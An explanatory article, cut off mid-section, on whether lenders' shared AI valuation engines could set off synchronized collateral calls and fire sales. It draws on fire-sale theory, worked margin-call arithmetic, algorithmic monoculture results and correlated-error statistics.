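# Shared AI valuation models and the risk of synchronized fire sales

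## How a valuation can force a sale

In a secured loan, the borrower pledges an asset, called collateral, that the lender may take and sell if the borrower does not repay. Hedge funds borrow against bonds and shares, property companies against buildings, and banks against the securities they hold. Someone must value the collateral before the loan is made and, for many of these loans, keep revaluing it until the borrower repays, because its value can change relative to the debt.

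Lenders have long used software to help estimate what assets are worth. Here, "valuation engine" means software that makes these estimates using machine learning (methods that learn patterns from data) or a large language model. If many lenders buy their engines from the same few suppliers, the engines could lower their estimates for the same assets at the same moment. Unconnected borrowers would then get demands for cash on the same day, and some of them would have to sell while many others were selling too. Nobody has yet traced an actual crash to shared AI valuations. The concern rests on economic theory, older episodes in which firms shared simpler formulas, experiments with AI models, and simulated markets.

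### One loan, from signing to collateral call

Take a fund that owns corporate bonds worth $10 million and wants to borrow against them. The value that the lender currently assigns to the bonds is the *mark*. The lender will not lend the full $10 million, since the bonds could lose value before it managed to sell them, so it holds back a share of the mark. That share is the *haircut*. With a haircut of 20% the fund can borrow $8 million, and in general:

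permitted loan = mark × (1 − haircut)

A month later the lender cuts the mark to $9 million, a markdown of 10%. The permitted loan drops to $7.2 million, but the fund still owes $8 million. The lender demands the $0.8 million difference. This demand is called a *collateral call*, or margin call, and the lender can make it even if the fund has paid all its interest on time.

A higher haircut has the same effect even if the mark does not change. If the lender leaves the bonds at $10 million but raises the haircut from 20% to 30%, the permitted loan falls to $7 million and the fund has to find $1 million. If the lender also cuts the mark to $9 million, the fund has to find $1.7 million.

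The fund now has three ways to respond. It can pay the $0.8 million in cash, if it has enough. It can pledge another $1 million of assets, since the lender applies the 20% haircut to new collateral too. Or it can sell assets and use the proceeds to pay down the loan. If it sells the pledged bonds, it has to sell far more than $0.8 million of them, because each bond it sells no longer supports the loan (the next section calculates the amount). If the fund does none of these things, it is in default, and the lender can sell the bonds itself. The lender wants its $8 million back and has little reason to hold out for a good price.

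Contracts often give the borrower only a day or so to respond to a collateral call. This short deadline is much of the reason forced sales bring low prices, because finding the buyer who values a particular bond most can take weeks. A seller who has only a day must take whatever offer is available. A *fire sale* is a forced sale at a price below what the asset would fetch if the seller could wait. The discount depends on how much is for sale and who is free to buy. The most likely buyers of a corporate bond are other funds that already hold similar bonds, and those funds may be facing collateral calls of their own.

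An ordinary home mortgage, however, generally carries no collateral call, so a fall in house prices does not by itself require a household to act. The later section on what lenders use today covers which contracts do carry calls.

### Where the mark comes from

The contract usually has the lender or an agent set the mark. The borrower may have a right to object, but the deadline keeps running in the meantime. The mark can come from a market, a model or a person.

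A market price is what someone has just paid for the same asset. It works well for listed shares and government bonds, which trade all day, and it is hard to dispute because people with money at stake set it. In a crisis, however, forced sellers can dominate trading, which makes the last price a fire-sale price. A lender who values collateral at that price passes the distress on to borrowers who had no need to sell.

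Many assets trade too seldom to have a current market price. A particular corporate bond may go weeks without a sale, and a particular house may go decades. A model price is an estimate that software makes by comparing the asset's features (the size and location of a house, the maturity and credit rating of a bond) with those of similar assets that did sell. For houses, this software is called an automated valuation model, or AVM. The estimates cost little, and a lender can update them as often as it likes. This helps with managing risk, but it also makes a sudden mass markdown possible, because one change to the model or its data can change thousands of valuations at once.

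A human appraisal is slower and more expensive than an automated one. A trained person inspects the property, picks comparable sales and writes down a judgement. Two appraisers often disagree about the same building, which is a defect for any single loan. Across a thousand loans, though, some appraisals tend to be too cautious and others too generous, so the calls that follow do not all arrive together. This benefit is only partial, because appraisers share training and habits and can err in the same direction.

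### The chain from shared engine to falling prices

The full concern is a sequence of five claims, and each needs the ones before it.

1. **Lenders use the same valuation engines, or similar ones.** They might license one product, or buy different products that draw on the same underlying model or the same data.
2. **The engines err together.** Sharing an engine guarantees this for lenders who run it in the same way on the same data. For engines from different suppliers it is an open empirical matter.
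3. **The markdowns trigger collateral calls.** This depends on the contract, on how much spare collateral the borrower has already posted, and on whether a person at the lender reviews the new mark before acting on it.
4. **Borrowers sell at once.** Those with cash or unpledged assets need not. The size of the sale depends on how many lack both.
5. **The selling lowers prices and feeds the next markdown.** For this to happen the engines must treat the distressed sales as ordinary evidence of value. An engine that discounted them, or a lender who waited, would interrupt the loop.

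Only the first two claims are specific to AI. Collateral calls, forced sales and falling prices have reinforced one another in crises that involved no machine learning, and that part of the sequence can follow any large enough markdown, whatever its cause. Shared AI models add a possible new trigger and a reason to expect markdowns to reach many borrowers on the same day instead of over several months.

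Each later section examines one or more of these links. The theory of leveraged firms and the record of past crises provide evidence on the calls and the sales. Data on banks' risk models under the Basel accords, the international rules on bank capital, help show whether firms that model the same risks get the same answers. Experiments on AI models test whether the models make the same mistakes. Simulated markets show how the later links operate when firms share a model. There is little data on how many lenders share an engine today, which limits what anyone can say about the first link.

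### Who has raised the concern

The general form of this argument predates current AI systems. Gensler and Bailey argued in *Deep Learning and Financial Stability* (November 2020) that broad adoption of deep learning, which is machine learning with many-layered neural networks, could over time make the financial system more uniform and interconnected. They described five pathways by which this could lead to fragility, and thought that rules written for an earlier era of data analysis would probably fall short. As chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Gensler later became one of the first regulators to propose rules on AI (Vereckey, *This 2020 paper details SEC chair's concerns about AI and finance*), but those rules dealt with conflicts of interest, not with firms relying on the same model.

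Official bodies took up the point once banks began to use generative AI. In *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, listed "market correlations" among the main AI-related vulnerabilities. It reasoned that widespread use of common AI models and data sources could make trading, lending and pricing more correlated, which could amplify stress and worsen shortages of cash. This is close to the concern here, because a collateral mark involves both lending and pricing. The Board listed the high concentration among suppliers of specialised hardware, cloud services and pre-trained models as a separate vulnerability. It also acknowledged that comprehensive data on AI adoption by financial firms did not exist. The available evidence suggested that firms used AI mostly for internal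 operations and regulatory compliance.

*Financial Stability in Focus*, published by the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee in April 2025, comes closer to the mechanism. It considers a case in which weaknesses common to widely used models lead many firms to misjudge the same risks, and so to misprice credit. It also makes a point central to the concern about shared models, that firms' collective behaviour can cause trouble even when supervisors have each firm's own risks under control. A lender can carefully check its valuation model and find it right on average without learning how many competitors rely on the same one.

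The same report gives reasons to be less alarmed. Intelligence from supervisors suggested that AI in credit risk management was "still in its infancy", and the tools some firms used to score applications, price loans and set aside provisions included long-established techniques. The Committee was also not sure that the market for AI would become concentrated. High costs and suppliers' tendency to own several layers of the technology make concentration more likely, but the wide availability of open-source models makes it less likely. However, about half of the firms that answered the Bank's 2024 survey on AI said they only partly understood the AI technologies they were using, which the Committee linked to the widespread use of models from outside vendors.

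Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned in February 2025, when he was its vice chair for supervision, that generative AI could "lead to herding behavior and the concentration of risk", as Treasury & Risk reported in *AI's speed presents risks to financial markets* (2025). He returned to the subject in Milan on 16 November 2026 with a speech on *some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2026). *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports Barr as saying that traders who used a small group of AI models with overlapping training data could respond to news in similar ways, and that a flaw the models shared, or manipulated inputs, could then disrupt markets more broadly. He added that firms did not yet use generative AI widely for autonomous trading.

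Barr's example was about traders. Extending it to lenders is a reasonable inference, because a lender's valuation model also turns the same news into a number. The lending version could be worse in one respect, since a trader chooses whether to sell on a signal, while a borrower facing a collateral call may have no choice. But lenders revalue many assets far less often than traders trade, which leaves more time for someone to notice a mistake.

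Officials pay much more attention to AI in general than to this mechanism. Coglianese (2026) noted in *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* that about 87% of the contacts the Fed surveyed for its November 2026 Financial Stability Report named AI as a salient risk. They cited cyberattacks, complicated financing of AI projects, and a slump in AI earnings that drags down the stock market, none of which requires two lenders to share a model.

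### Shared error and common shock

A slump in AI earnings would bring down the value of many portfolios on the same day, and lenders would be right to mark them down. Everything that follows could look just like the shared-engine scenario, with calls going out together and borrowers selling together. Telling the two apart takes a definition. Write lender *i*'s mark as

*mᵢ* = *v* + *eᵢ*

where *v* is the price the asset would fetch in an unhurried sale and *eᵢ* is the lender's error. A *common shock* is a fall in *v*, which correct models would all report. A *shared error* is a mistake that several models make together, so that *e₁*, *e₂* and *e₃* all move the same way while *v* stays where it was. *Error correlation* measures how far two models' errors move together, from 0 when they are unrelated to 1 when they are identical.

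Suppose three lenders in one town use the same AVM and lend to landlords against rental houses, on contracts that allow collateral calls. A typical house would sell for $300,000 given a few months. With a 25% haircut, a landlord has borrowed $225,000 against it. Then the AVM's estimate drops to $255,000. The permitted loan is now $191,250, so the landlord gets a call for $33,750, as does every other landlord in town with a similar house and loan.

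One possibility is that the town's largest employer has closed, people are leaving, and the house really would sell for only $255,000. This is a common shock, and three different engines, if accurate, would have produced the same markdown and the same calls. Using different suppliers would not have helped.

In the other version, nothing has happened to the town. The supplier has loaded a batch of foreclosure auctions into the AVM as if they were ordinary sales, so it now underestimates every house by $45,000, and all three lenders share the error. If they had used AVMs with unrelated errors, one lender might have sent out mistaken calls while the other two did not, and its landlords could have refinanced with a competitor.

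A real markdown can combine a common shock with a model error. If the house is now worth $285,000 and the AVM reports $255,000, then $15,000 of the markdown is common shock and $30,000 is error. The lender sees only the total, and the quickest way to separate the two would be to watch what houses sell for in unhurried sales over the following months. But if enough landlords have to sell in the meantime, prices may fall to $255,000 anyway, and those sales will then seem to confirm an estimate that was wrong when it was made.

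## How markdowns spread through leveraged firms

Forced sales can push the price of a $300,000 house down to $255,000 only if nobody offers more. Normally, many people would gladly buy a house, a bond or an aircraft for 15% less than it is worth, so a theory of fire sales has to explain why they don't when owners are forced to sell.

### Why the natural buyers are short of money

Shleifer and Vishny (1992), in *Liquidation Values and Debt Capacity*, explain low prices in forced sales by looking at who the buyers are. When an airline must sell jets to repay a loan, the buyer with the most use for them is another airline. But whatever hurt the seller, perhaps a recession or a jump in fuel prices, has probably hurt its competitors too, so they have little cash and may be selling jets of their own. The jets then go to someone who can do less with them and will pay less.

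A firm that expects to sell cheaply in a bad year therefore has a reason to borrow less in a good one. Shleifer and Vishny used this to explain why debt levels differ between industries and over the business cycle. That incentive is probably too weak to protect everyone, because each firm considers its own losses from selling cheaply but not the losses its sales cause others.

In *Fire Sales in Finance and Macroeconomics* (2011), Shleifer and Vishny applied the argument to securities. The natural buyers of a security often hold similar ones bought with borrowed money, so when prices fall, they lose the capital they would need to buy more.

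### Ten funds and a 5% markdown

Some arithmetic shows how large the selling can get. A fund holds assets marked at 100, owes 80 and faces a 20% haircut, so it has borrowed as much as its lender allows. The lender then cuts the mark by 5%. The permitted loan drops to 76, and the fund owes 4 too much. Each sale also lowers the permitted loan, so if the fund sells an amount *x* at the current mark and repays debt with the money, it needs

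80 − *x* = 0.8 × (95 − *x*)

so *x* = 20. The sale always equals the shortfall divided by the haircut, which here makes it five times the shortfall. This assumes that sales settle at the current mark. If buyers paid only 98% of the mark, the fund would have to sell 22.2.

If the lender also raises the haircut to 25%, as one New York bank did for certain borrowers in the crash of October 1987, the condition becomes 80 − *x* = 0.75 × (95 − *x*), and the fund has to sell 35.

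Ten such funds sell 200 in the first case and 350 in the second. Suppose every 100 of sales cuts the market price by 1%, and lenders lower their marks by the same percentage. In the first case the price drops 2%. After these sales, each fund holds 75 of assets against 60 of debt, and the lender marks the 75 down to 73.5. The fund may now owe only 58.8, so it is 1.2 over the limit and sells another 6. Together the ten funds sell 60, which cuts the price by a further 0.6% and sets off a third, smaller round.

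If lenders at first mark down only two of the ten funds, those two sell 40 in total and the price falls 0.4%. The other eight received no margin call in the first round, but they hold the same assets, so their lenders now mark those assets down by 0.4% and each fund has to sell 1.6. Together the eight account for 12.8 of the 15.2 sold in the second round.

| Starting point | First round | Second round | Third round | Total sold | Fall in market price |
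|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten funds marked down, haircut stays at 20% | 200 | 60 | 16.2 | 276 | 2.7% |
| Ten funds marked down, haircut rises to 25% | 350 | 63 | 9.8 | 423 | 4.2% |
| Two funds marked down, haircut stays at 20% | 40 | 15.2 | 5.7 | 61 | 0.6% |
| Two funds marked down, haircut rises to 25% for those two | 70 | 24.9 | 8.6 | 103 | 1.0% |

Selling shrinks from round to round in every row. When the lenders mark down all ten funds, a higher haircut makes the first round much larger but hardly changes the second, because by then the funds hold less and owe less. That depends on the lenders stopping at 25%. If the 3.5% price fall leads them to ask for 30%, each of the ten funds has to sell 14.9 in the second round instead of 6.3. When the lenders mark down only two funds, the higher haircut enlarges the second round from 15.2 to 24.9, because the price has fallen by 0.7% instead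 of 0.4% and the other eight funds, which have sold nothing yet, take that fall on their full holdings.

In the table, marking down ten funds produces about four and a half times as much selling as marking down two, which is slightly less than proportional. A shared-engine error that hits ten funds at once therefore does no more damage per fund in this example than five separate errors that hit two funds each. Any extra harm from synchronized errors must come through something the example leaves out, and spare cash is a good candidate.

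If each fund holds 1 of cash on top of its 100 of assets and the haircut stays at 20%, two funds marked down by their lenders spend their cash and sell 15 each. The price falls 0.3%, and the other eight funds get margin calls of 0.24 each, which they pay from cash without selling. Total sales stop at about 32. If the lenders mark down all ten funds, every fund has spent its cash before the second round begins, and sales reach 212 over three rounds, more than six times the two-fund total. The correlation of model errors matters partly because an error shared by all the funds leaves none able to absorb the price fall without selling.

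### The loss spiral and the margin spiral

The example assumes that the haircut rises. Brunnermeier and Pedersen (2009), in *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity*, worked out when lenders would want to raise it. Their model has customers who want to sell before matching buyers arrive, speculators (dealers or hedge funds) who buy in the meantime with borrowed money, and financiers who lend to the speculators. The financier sets the haircut, called the margin in the paper, so that the price has only a small chance, such as 1%, of falling by more than that amount before the next period. This is a value-at-risk (VaR) rule, where VaR is the loss that a position should exceed only with a stated small probability.

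Two feedback loops follow. In the *loss spiral*, speculators who already hold the asset lose money when its price falls, so they must sell, and the price falls again. The 20% rows of the table show only this loop. In the *margin spiral*, the falling price leads the financier to expect bigger price swings and demand a larger margin, so speculators must sell even if they have lost nothing.

The margin spiral depends on what the financier knows. In the simplest version of Brunnermeier and Pedersen's numerical example, a financier who sees only prices sets

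margin per share = 2.326 × (10 + 0.3 × size of the last price change)

Here 10 is the asset's normal volatility, 0.3 sets how much a large price move raises expected volatility, and multiplying volatility by 2.326 gives the loss that has a 1% chance of being exceeded. The margin is 23.3 if the price has not moved and 44.2 after a fall of 30. This financier cannot tell whether bad news or forced selling caused the fall, so the margin is the same in either case.

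When forced selling pushes an asset's price below its fundamental value, a financier who knows that value can lower the margin by the full size of the gap, because the price should recover and the expected gain protects the loan. Informed lenders therefore dampen the spiral of falling prices and forced sales.

A valuation engine that can distinguish an asset's worth from its fire-sale price would let a lender behave like the informed financier and leave its borrowers alone, but an engine that learns mainly from the latest sales would make its lender behave like the financier who sees only prices. Even a very good engine might not make lenders patient, though. In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model, the informed financier knows that the price will recover in the next period. When they instead let the matching buyers arrive at an unpredictable time, the benefit of being informed disappeared.

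The two loops also make each other worse. In the model, each dollar that speculators lose lowers the price by 1/(*k* − *l*). The term *k* grows with the margin and with customers' willingness to hold more of the asset when it gets cheaper. The term *l* is the extra money speculators need for each unit that the price falls, because margins rise and because speculators lose money on existing positions. If *k* is 10 and neither loop operates, the price falls 0.100 per dollar lost. It falls 0.125 if only rising margins contribute, adding 2 to *l*, and 0.143 if only losses contribute, adding 3. With both loops, *l* is 5 and the price falls 0.200. Together the loops add 0.100 to the fall, more than the 0.068 sum of their separate effects.

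Brunnermeier and Pedersen also found that a market's price can drop abruptly when speculators lose capital. In their example, a share is worth 120 and speculators have 900 of capital. The price can settle at 120 or at about 94, and nothing about the asset determines which. If the speculators first lose 150, a sixth of their capital, the price can no longer settle at 120. The model is highly stylised, with four dates and risk-neutral traders, so its numbers don't describe any actual market. But it gives a second reason, besides the cash buffers, why ten simultaneous calls could do more than five times the damage of two.

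### From one bank to others with the same assets

The eight funds that got no call at first were hurt because they held what the other two were selling. *Vulnerable Banks* (Greenwood, Landier and Thesmar, 2011) presents a way to measure this effect with balance-sheet data. In its model, a loss pushes a bank's debt too high relative to its equity, the owners' money that absorbs losses. The bank then sells the same fraction of each asset it owns until it returns to its usual leverage. Each euro of sales lowers prices by a fixed amount, and every bank that holds those assets takes a loss.

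A bank's contribution to the damage is the product of its size, its leverage, its initial loss, and how much it holds of hard-to-sell assets that other banks also own. Greenwood and colleagues separately measure how much other banks' selling hurts a bank. A small bank with a lot of debt may be very exposed to that selling but sell too little itself to hurt others.

"Vulnerable Banks" applies its model to the 90 largest banks in the European Union, using data from the July 2011 stress tests and assuming a 50% write-off of the government debt of Greece, Ireland, Italy, Portugal and Spain. The write-off would have wiped out 40.1% of the banks' combined equity. One round of selling would have added losses of 245% of equity, for a total of about 285%, leaving the banks insolvent as a group. The 245% figure rests on an extreme scenario and a guess that €10 billion of sales lowers the price of any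 asset by 0.1%. Actual share prices offer a rougher check. Between the end of 2009 and September 2011, banks that were more exposed to others' selling in the model had lower stock returns, by about 5 percentage points for each standard deviation of exposure. The sample was only 49 banks, and exposure by itself explained 9% of the differences in their returns.

The banks in that calculation return to their old leverage completely and at once. Duarte and Eisenbach (2013), in *Fire-Sale Spillovers and Systemic Risk*, thought this assumption too strong and estimated how fast banks adjust. They applied the same hypothetical shock to US bank holding companies in every quarter from 1999 to 2016. The resulting index of vulnerability began to climb quickly in 2004 and had tripled by 2008. Part of the rise came from the estimated pace at which banks cut their leverage, which increased by more than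 half after 2006. These are estimates of what a shock would have done, since actual fire-sale losses are very hard to separate from other crisis losses.

Overlapping holdings can make fire sales more or less damaging, depending on which asset the shock hits. Greenwood and colleagues showed that if the shock hits an asset that is hard to sell, banks with identical mixed portfolios can raise part of the money from their liquid assets, which does less damage than specialised banks selling only the asset that was hit. If the shock hits a liquid asset, the mixed banks end up selling illiquid ones as well, and keeping the illiquid assets in separate banks would have been safer. For most of their sample period, Duarte and Eisenbach found the US system over 20% more vulnerable than a hypothetical system of identical banks with the same total assets and leverage. Lenders that spread a given asset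 evenly among many similar borrowers could therefore reduce the damage or increase it. A shared mark is a separate problem, because it determines how many of those borrowers get a margin call on the same day.

### What a spiral needs

For the ten funds, with the haircut fixed, the size of each round compared with the one before is

(1 − haircut) / haircut × total holdings × price fall per unit sold

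After the first sale the funds together hold 750, so the ratio of the second round of sales to the first is 4 × 750 × 0.01%, or 0.3. If the ratio is above 1, each round is bigger than the last. It would reach 1 here if every 100 of sales cut the price by 3.3% instead of 1%.

The formula contains three of the conditions for a serious spiral. Leverage sets the first term, which is 1 with a 50% haircut, 4 with a 20% haircut and 19 with a 5% haircut. Overlapping holdings set the second, because only assets that leveraged firms hold in common count towards the total. A thin market, one with few ready buyers, raises the third. Investors can also force a mutual fund to sell by withdrawing their money, even if the fund has no leverage. *LRISK* (Jourde, Saillard and Van Dijk, 2026) measures this risk by combining withdrawals that hit many funds together with overlapping portfolios and liquidity spirals.

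The remaining two conditions determine whether anyone has to act on the formula. First, the borrowers must have little spare cash. In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model, the price stays at the asset's true value as long as speculators have plenty of capital, even if they take small losses. Second, the lenders must revalue often. A lender that marks its collateral once a year may never see a price dip that lasts a month, so a supplier that fixes its valuation engine before the next mark does no harm. Daily marks pass every dip on to the borrower, whether or not the valuation is correct.

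### When the market price exposes the error

Market prices limit the damage from valuation errors in heavily traded assets. If an engine marks a share at 95 while people are paying 100 for it, everyone can see the mistake, and the lender would normally use the market price anyway. Even if the lender insisted on 95, the fund in the example could sell a sixth of its shares at 100, repay 16.7 of debt and satisfy the lender, losing only trading fees. In a deep market the sale would hardly move the price, so no other fund would get a margin call.

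This is persuasive for errors in the mark, but less reassuring about many firms selling together for other reasons. As Pedersen noted in *When Everyone Runs for the Exit* (2009), investors who tried to leave the same positions in August 2007 moved the prices of even large American companies' shares, though much of the move reversed within days. Kohli, in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026), simulated AI agents that manage share portfolios and found that the agents' shared opinions mostly moved money from one share to another, while market-wide selling came from automatic rules that cut risk at the same moment. A collateral call is a rule of that kind. The number of firms that have to sell on the same trigger is therefore the thing to watch in liquid markets, where a faulty engine is unlikely to be that trigger.

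Illiquid assets often have no recent market price to check a valuation against. If a bond last traded three weeks ago, a borrower who disputes a valuation of 95 can only offer another estimate, which may come from the same model. If the valuation is too low, the error lasts until enough unforced sales contradict it, and forced sales may seem to confirm it before then.

Loans against assets that seldom trade are dangerous when the lender also revalues the assets often and can demand cash if their value falls. A short-term loan against thinly traded corporate bonds fits that description. Lenders have tended to revalue the least liquid assets rarely, and many loans against buildings give the lender no right to demand cash when the value falls. Valuation engines could increase the number of dangerous loans, because they make daily revaluations cheap for assets that used to be appraised once a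 year.

A fund that holds both liquid shares and illiquid bonds may meet a margin call on the bonds by selling the shares. This moves the selling to a market that can absorb it, which is good for everyone else, but it leaves the fund with a portfolio that is harder to sell if another call comes.

### Whether outside buyers step in

The other common reply is that pension funds, insurers and private investors will buy, since they have money and many of them have no lender who can demand repayment. In theory, there is no spiral if enough of them are ready to buy. Spillovers in Greenwood and colleagues' model are exactly zero when sales have no price impact, and the 2014 version of *Vulnerable Banks* makes the whole effect conditional on potential buyers being limited.

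Outsiders are often slow to buy, though. Brunnermeier and Pedersen assume that fresh capital takes time to arrive, and they cite evidence from convertible bonds, whose prices drifted well away from fundamental value after the hedge funds that normally trade them lost capital. Outsiders also know less about the asset than its usual holders do, so they will want a discount to cover the work of analysing it and the chance of being wrong.

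A shared engine might add a difficulty that older fire sales did not have. In the usual account, the natural buyers know the asset is cheap but lack the money to buy it. After a shared error, an investor with plenty of money might look up the bond in the same engine, see 95, and conclude that 95 is a fair price. Nobody has shown this happening, and it would not stop every buyer. An investor who does independent analysis could profit from the error, and would profit more from a larger one. Outside buyers are thus a better defence against a valuation that is 30% too low than against one that is 5% too low, because the profit from the smaller error may not cover the cost of the analysis.

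A lender could also break the loop by waiting, if it suspects the mark is wrong. Whether waiting is sensible depends on what the other lenders do. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, model a choice of this sort for traders. Each one decides whether to run or stay, and a crisis occurs if the share who run exceeds the resilience of the system, which lies between 0 and 1. Staying costs *c* and pays *b* if no crisis comes. A trader who runs gets out with probability *p* if human, and always if an AI. If a fraction *μ* of the traders are AIs, a crisis occurs whenever resilience is below

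(*c*/*b*) × [(1 − *μ*) × *p* + *μ*]

With *c*/*b* at 0.5 and *p* at 0.8, the threshold is 0.4 when all the traders are human and 0.5 when all are AIs. A system with a resilience of 0.45 would therefore survive if its traders were human but fail if they were AIs, even with the same assets. Danielsson and Uthemann add that common data and similar models make it easier for AI traders to run together without agreeing to. Their result is theoretical and concerns traders, but a lender holding collateral that other lenders also hold faces much the same choice. If it waits while the others sell, it will sell last, at the lowest price.

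## When sharing a model makes the group worse off

Lenders who all rely on one valuation model are an example of *algorithmic monoculture*. Researchers took the term from farming, where planting one crop everywhere lets a single disease destroy the whole harvest.

A shared model can do harm in ordinary conditions, not just in the unusual ones the farming comparison suggests. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that this can happen even if the shared model is more accurate than whatever each firm used before.

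### Two firms hiring from one list

Their setting is hiring, and it rests on four premises.

1. Two firms want to hire one person each from the same applicants. An applicant is worth the same to either firm, but neither firm knows how much.
2. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that a vendor sells to both. The two evaluators are equally accurate, and their mistakes are unrelated. The algorithm is more accurate than either, but it gives both firms the identical ranking.
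3. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available.
4. The group's success is the total worth of the two people hired.

If both firms use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice, and both firms pass over an applicant whom the algorithm wrongly ranks at the bottom. If the second firm uses its own evaluator, it assesses the remaining applicants independently and may spot that applicant.

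A small example shows how this can outweigh the algorithm's greater accuracy. Say that three applicants are worth 2, 1 and 0, and that rankings follow the Mallows model, one of those Kleinberg and Raghavan use, in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs of applicants it puts in the wrong order. With accuracy settings of 1.5 for the evaluators and 1.58 for the algorithm, an evaluator ranks the best applicant first 47.4% of the time and the algorithm does so 49.2% of the time. A firm can then expect to hire someone worth:

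| | Competitor uses its own evaluator | Competitor uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 1.152 | 1.143 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.178 | 1.147 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever its competitor does. So both firms adopt it and each gets 1.147, less than the 1.152 each would have gotten if both had kept their evaluators. Braess' paradox is a similar effect in traffic, in which a new road slows every driver down.

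Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, however good the evaluators are, some better algorithm produces this result if two conditions hold. The first condition is that when two independent rankings disagree about the best applicant, the first choice on either list is still better, on average, than the second choice on the same list. This makes an independent ranking more useful to the second firm than an equally accurate shared one. The other is that the second firm does better when its competitor chose with a less accurate ranking, because better applicants remain.

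The proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as the firms' evaluators. If one firm uses it, the other prefers to keep its own evaluator. As the algorithm improves, the second firm reaches a point where it does equally well with either. Both options then leave it worse off than if both firms used evaluators, because its evaluator gives it less when its competitor uses the algorithm. If the algorithm is slightly better still, each firm's better choice is to adopt it, but together they do worse than if both had kept their evaluators.

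The loss is usually small. Kleinberg and Raghavan put it at about 4% in one case with three applicants, and in a case with three firms, each firm got 0.551 instead of 0.552. If the algorithm is much better than the evaluators, both firms gain from sharing it. Under the Plackett-Luce model, another standard ranking formula, sharing makes no difference. In one example with 15 applicants, a firm did better using the same ranking as its competitor than using an independent one of equal quality.

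*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) limits how much the group can lose, a question that the 2021 paper, co-written by Jon Kleinberg, left open. With any number of firms and rankings, the firms' self-interested choices achieve at least half of the best possible total, provided that no applicant has negative worth and that rankings are more likely to put any two applicants in the right order than the wrong one. The guarantee weakens as rankings become systematically biased, and it disappears if the bias has no limit. This matters for valuation because a shared error is a systematic bias.

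### What carries over to collateral

Lenders have the same incentive as the firms in the theorem. Each lender compares the engine's accuracy with that of its current method and ignores the effect on everyone else. Lenders may care even less about that effect than the firms do, because the firms split the loss between them. When a shared engine undervalues a bond, much of the loss falls on borrowers who have to sell and on other holders of the bond. Lenders may also have few engines to choose from, since scarce computing power, staff and data favour large suppliers, as Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) argue in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*.

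The theorem's mechanism does not apply to collateral markets, though. It depends on one firm's hire being unavailable to the next, whereas ten lenders can all mark down the same bond. The theorem also concerns rankings. An engine that undervalued every asset by 10% would still rank them perfectly and do no harm in hiring, but it could trigger collateral calls on all of them. Finally, an applicant's worth is fixed in the model, while forced sales can lower the price of the asset being valued. The theorem explains why lenders might converge on one engine even if it hurts them as a group, but it gives no estimate of the damage in a collateral market.

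### How many opinions ten lenders have

A formula from statistics comes closer to the problem. Suppose that *N* lenders value the same asset, that each one's error has variance *s*², and that the average correlation between any two lenders' errors is *r*. The variance of the average error is then

(1 − *r*)*s*²/*N* + *r* *s*²

The formula follows from the variance of the sum of the *N* errors. Each error contributes *s*², each of the *N*(*N* − 1) ordered pairs of lenders contributes *r* *s*², and averaging divides the total by *N*². Adding lenders shrinks the term that contains *N* but doesn't affect *r* *s*², which Ross, So and colleagues (2026) call the floor in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. In an experiment with seven language models making trading decisions, they measured a floor of about 0.010 against a single-model variance of 0.021, which implies an *r* of about 0.48.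 Trading decisions are not valuations, so 0.48 is only a plausible figure for the calculations here. A later section covers measurements for different models and tasks.

With a typical error (*s*, the standard deviation) of 10% and an *r* of 0.48, the average of ten lenders' marks has a typical error of about 7.3%. If their errors were unrelated, it would be 3.2%. With *r* still at 0.48, a hundred lenders would reduce the error to about 7.0%, and no number of lenders could bring it below 6.9%.

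Another way to express this is the effective number of independent valuers,

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)

which is about 1.9 for the ten lenders and can never exceed 1/*r*, or about 2.1. The idea is decades old. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources gives as much information as a smaller number of independent ones.

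But each lender makes collateral calls based on its own mark, not the lenders' average. If one lender's mark is 10% too low and another's is 10% too high, the first still makes its call. Suppose the asset's value has not changed, errors follow a normal distribution, and a lender makes a call whenever its mark is at least 10% too low. Each lender then has a 16% chance of making a mistaken call, however correlated the lenders' errors are.

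| Ten lenders with | Average number of mistaken calls | Chance that five or more call together | Chance that all ten do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten engines, unrelated errors | 1.6 | 1.3% | Almost none |
| Ten engines, correlation of 0.48 | 1.6 | 11% | 0.4% |
| One shared engine | 1.6 | 16% | 16% |

Correlation doesn't change the average number of mistaken calls, but it makes them arrive together. As the last section showed, simultaneous calls can exhaust borrowers' spare cash.

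Neither *r* nor the effective number fully describes this clustering. If six of the ten lenders share one engine and the other four have engines with unrelated errors, five or more lenders call together 16% of the time, compared with 11% for ten engines with a correlation of 0.48. Yet the first market looks safer, because its average correlation is only 0.33 and its effective number is 2.5. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) describes the same problem in language models that judge other models' answers. Mistakes concentrated in a subgroup of judges could lower the measured correlation while making the majority's verdicts less reliable. An average across a lending market could hide a dominant supplier in the same way.

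### From profit to survival

In a crisis, lenders watch each other closely, but the table assumes that they act only on their own marks. In the run-or-stay model from the last section, Danielsson and Uthemann assume that financial firms maximise profit subject to not going bankrupt. The bankruptcy condition has little effect in normal times, but once a firm thinks its survival is in doubt, it hoards cash and sells risky assets. Each firm's selling hurts the others, so each has a reason to sell first. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to shorten this switch from days or weeks to minutes or hours, because it can read a situation and act on it faster than people can.

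The last section covered the effect of speed on the crisis threshold. Two other mechanisms in the model bear more directly on shared engines.

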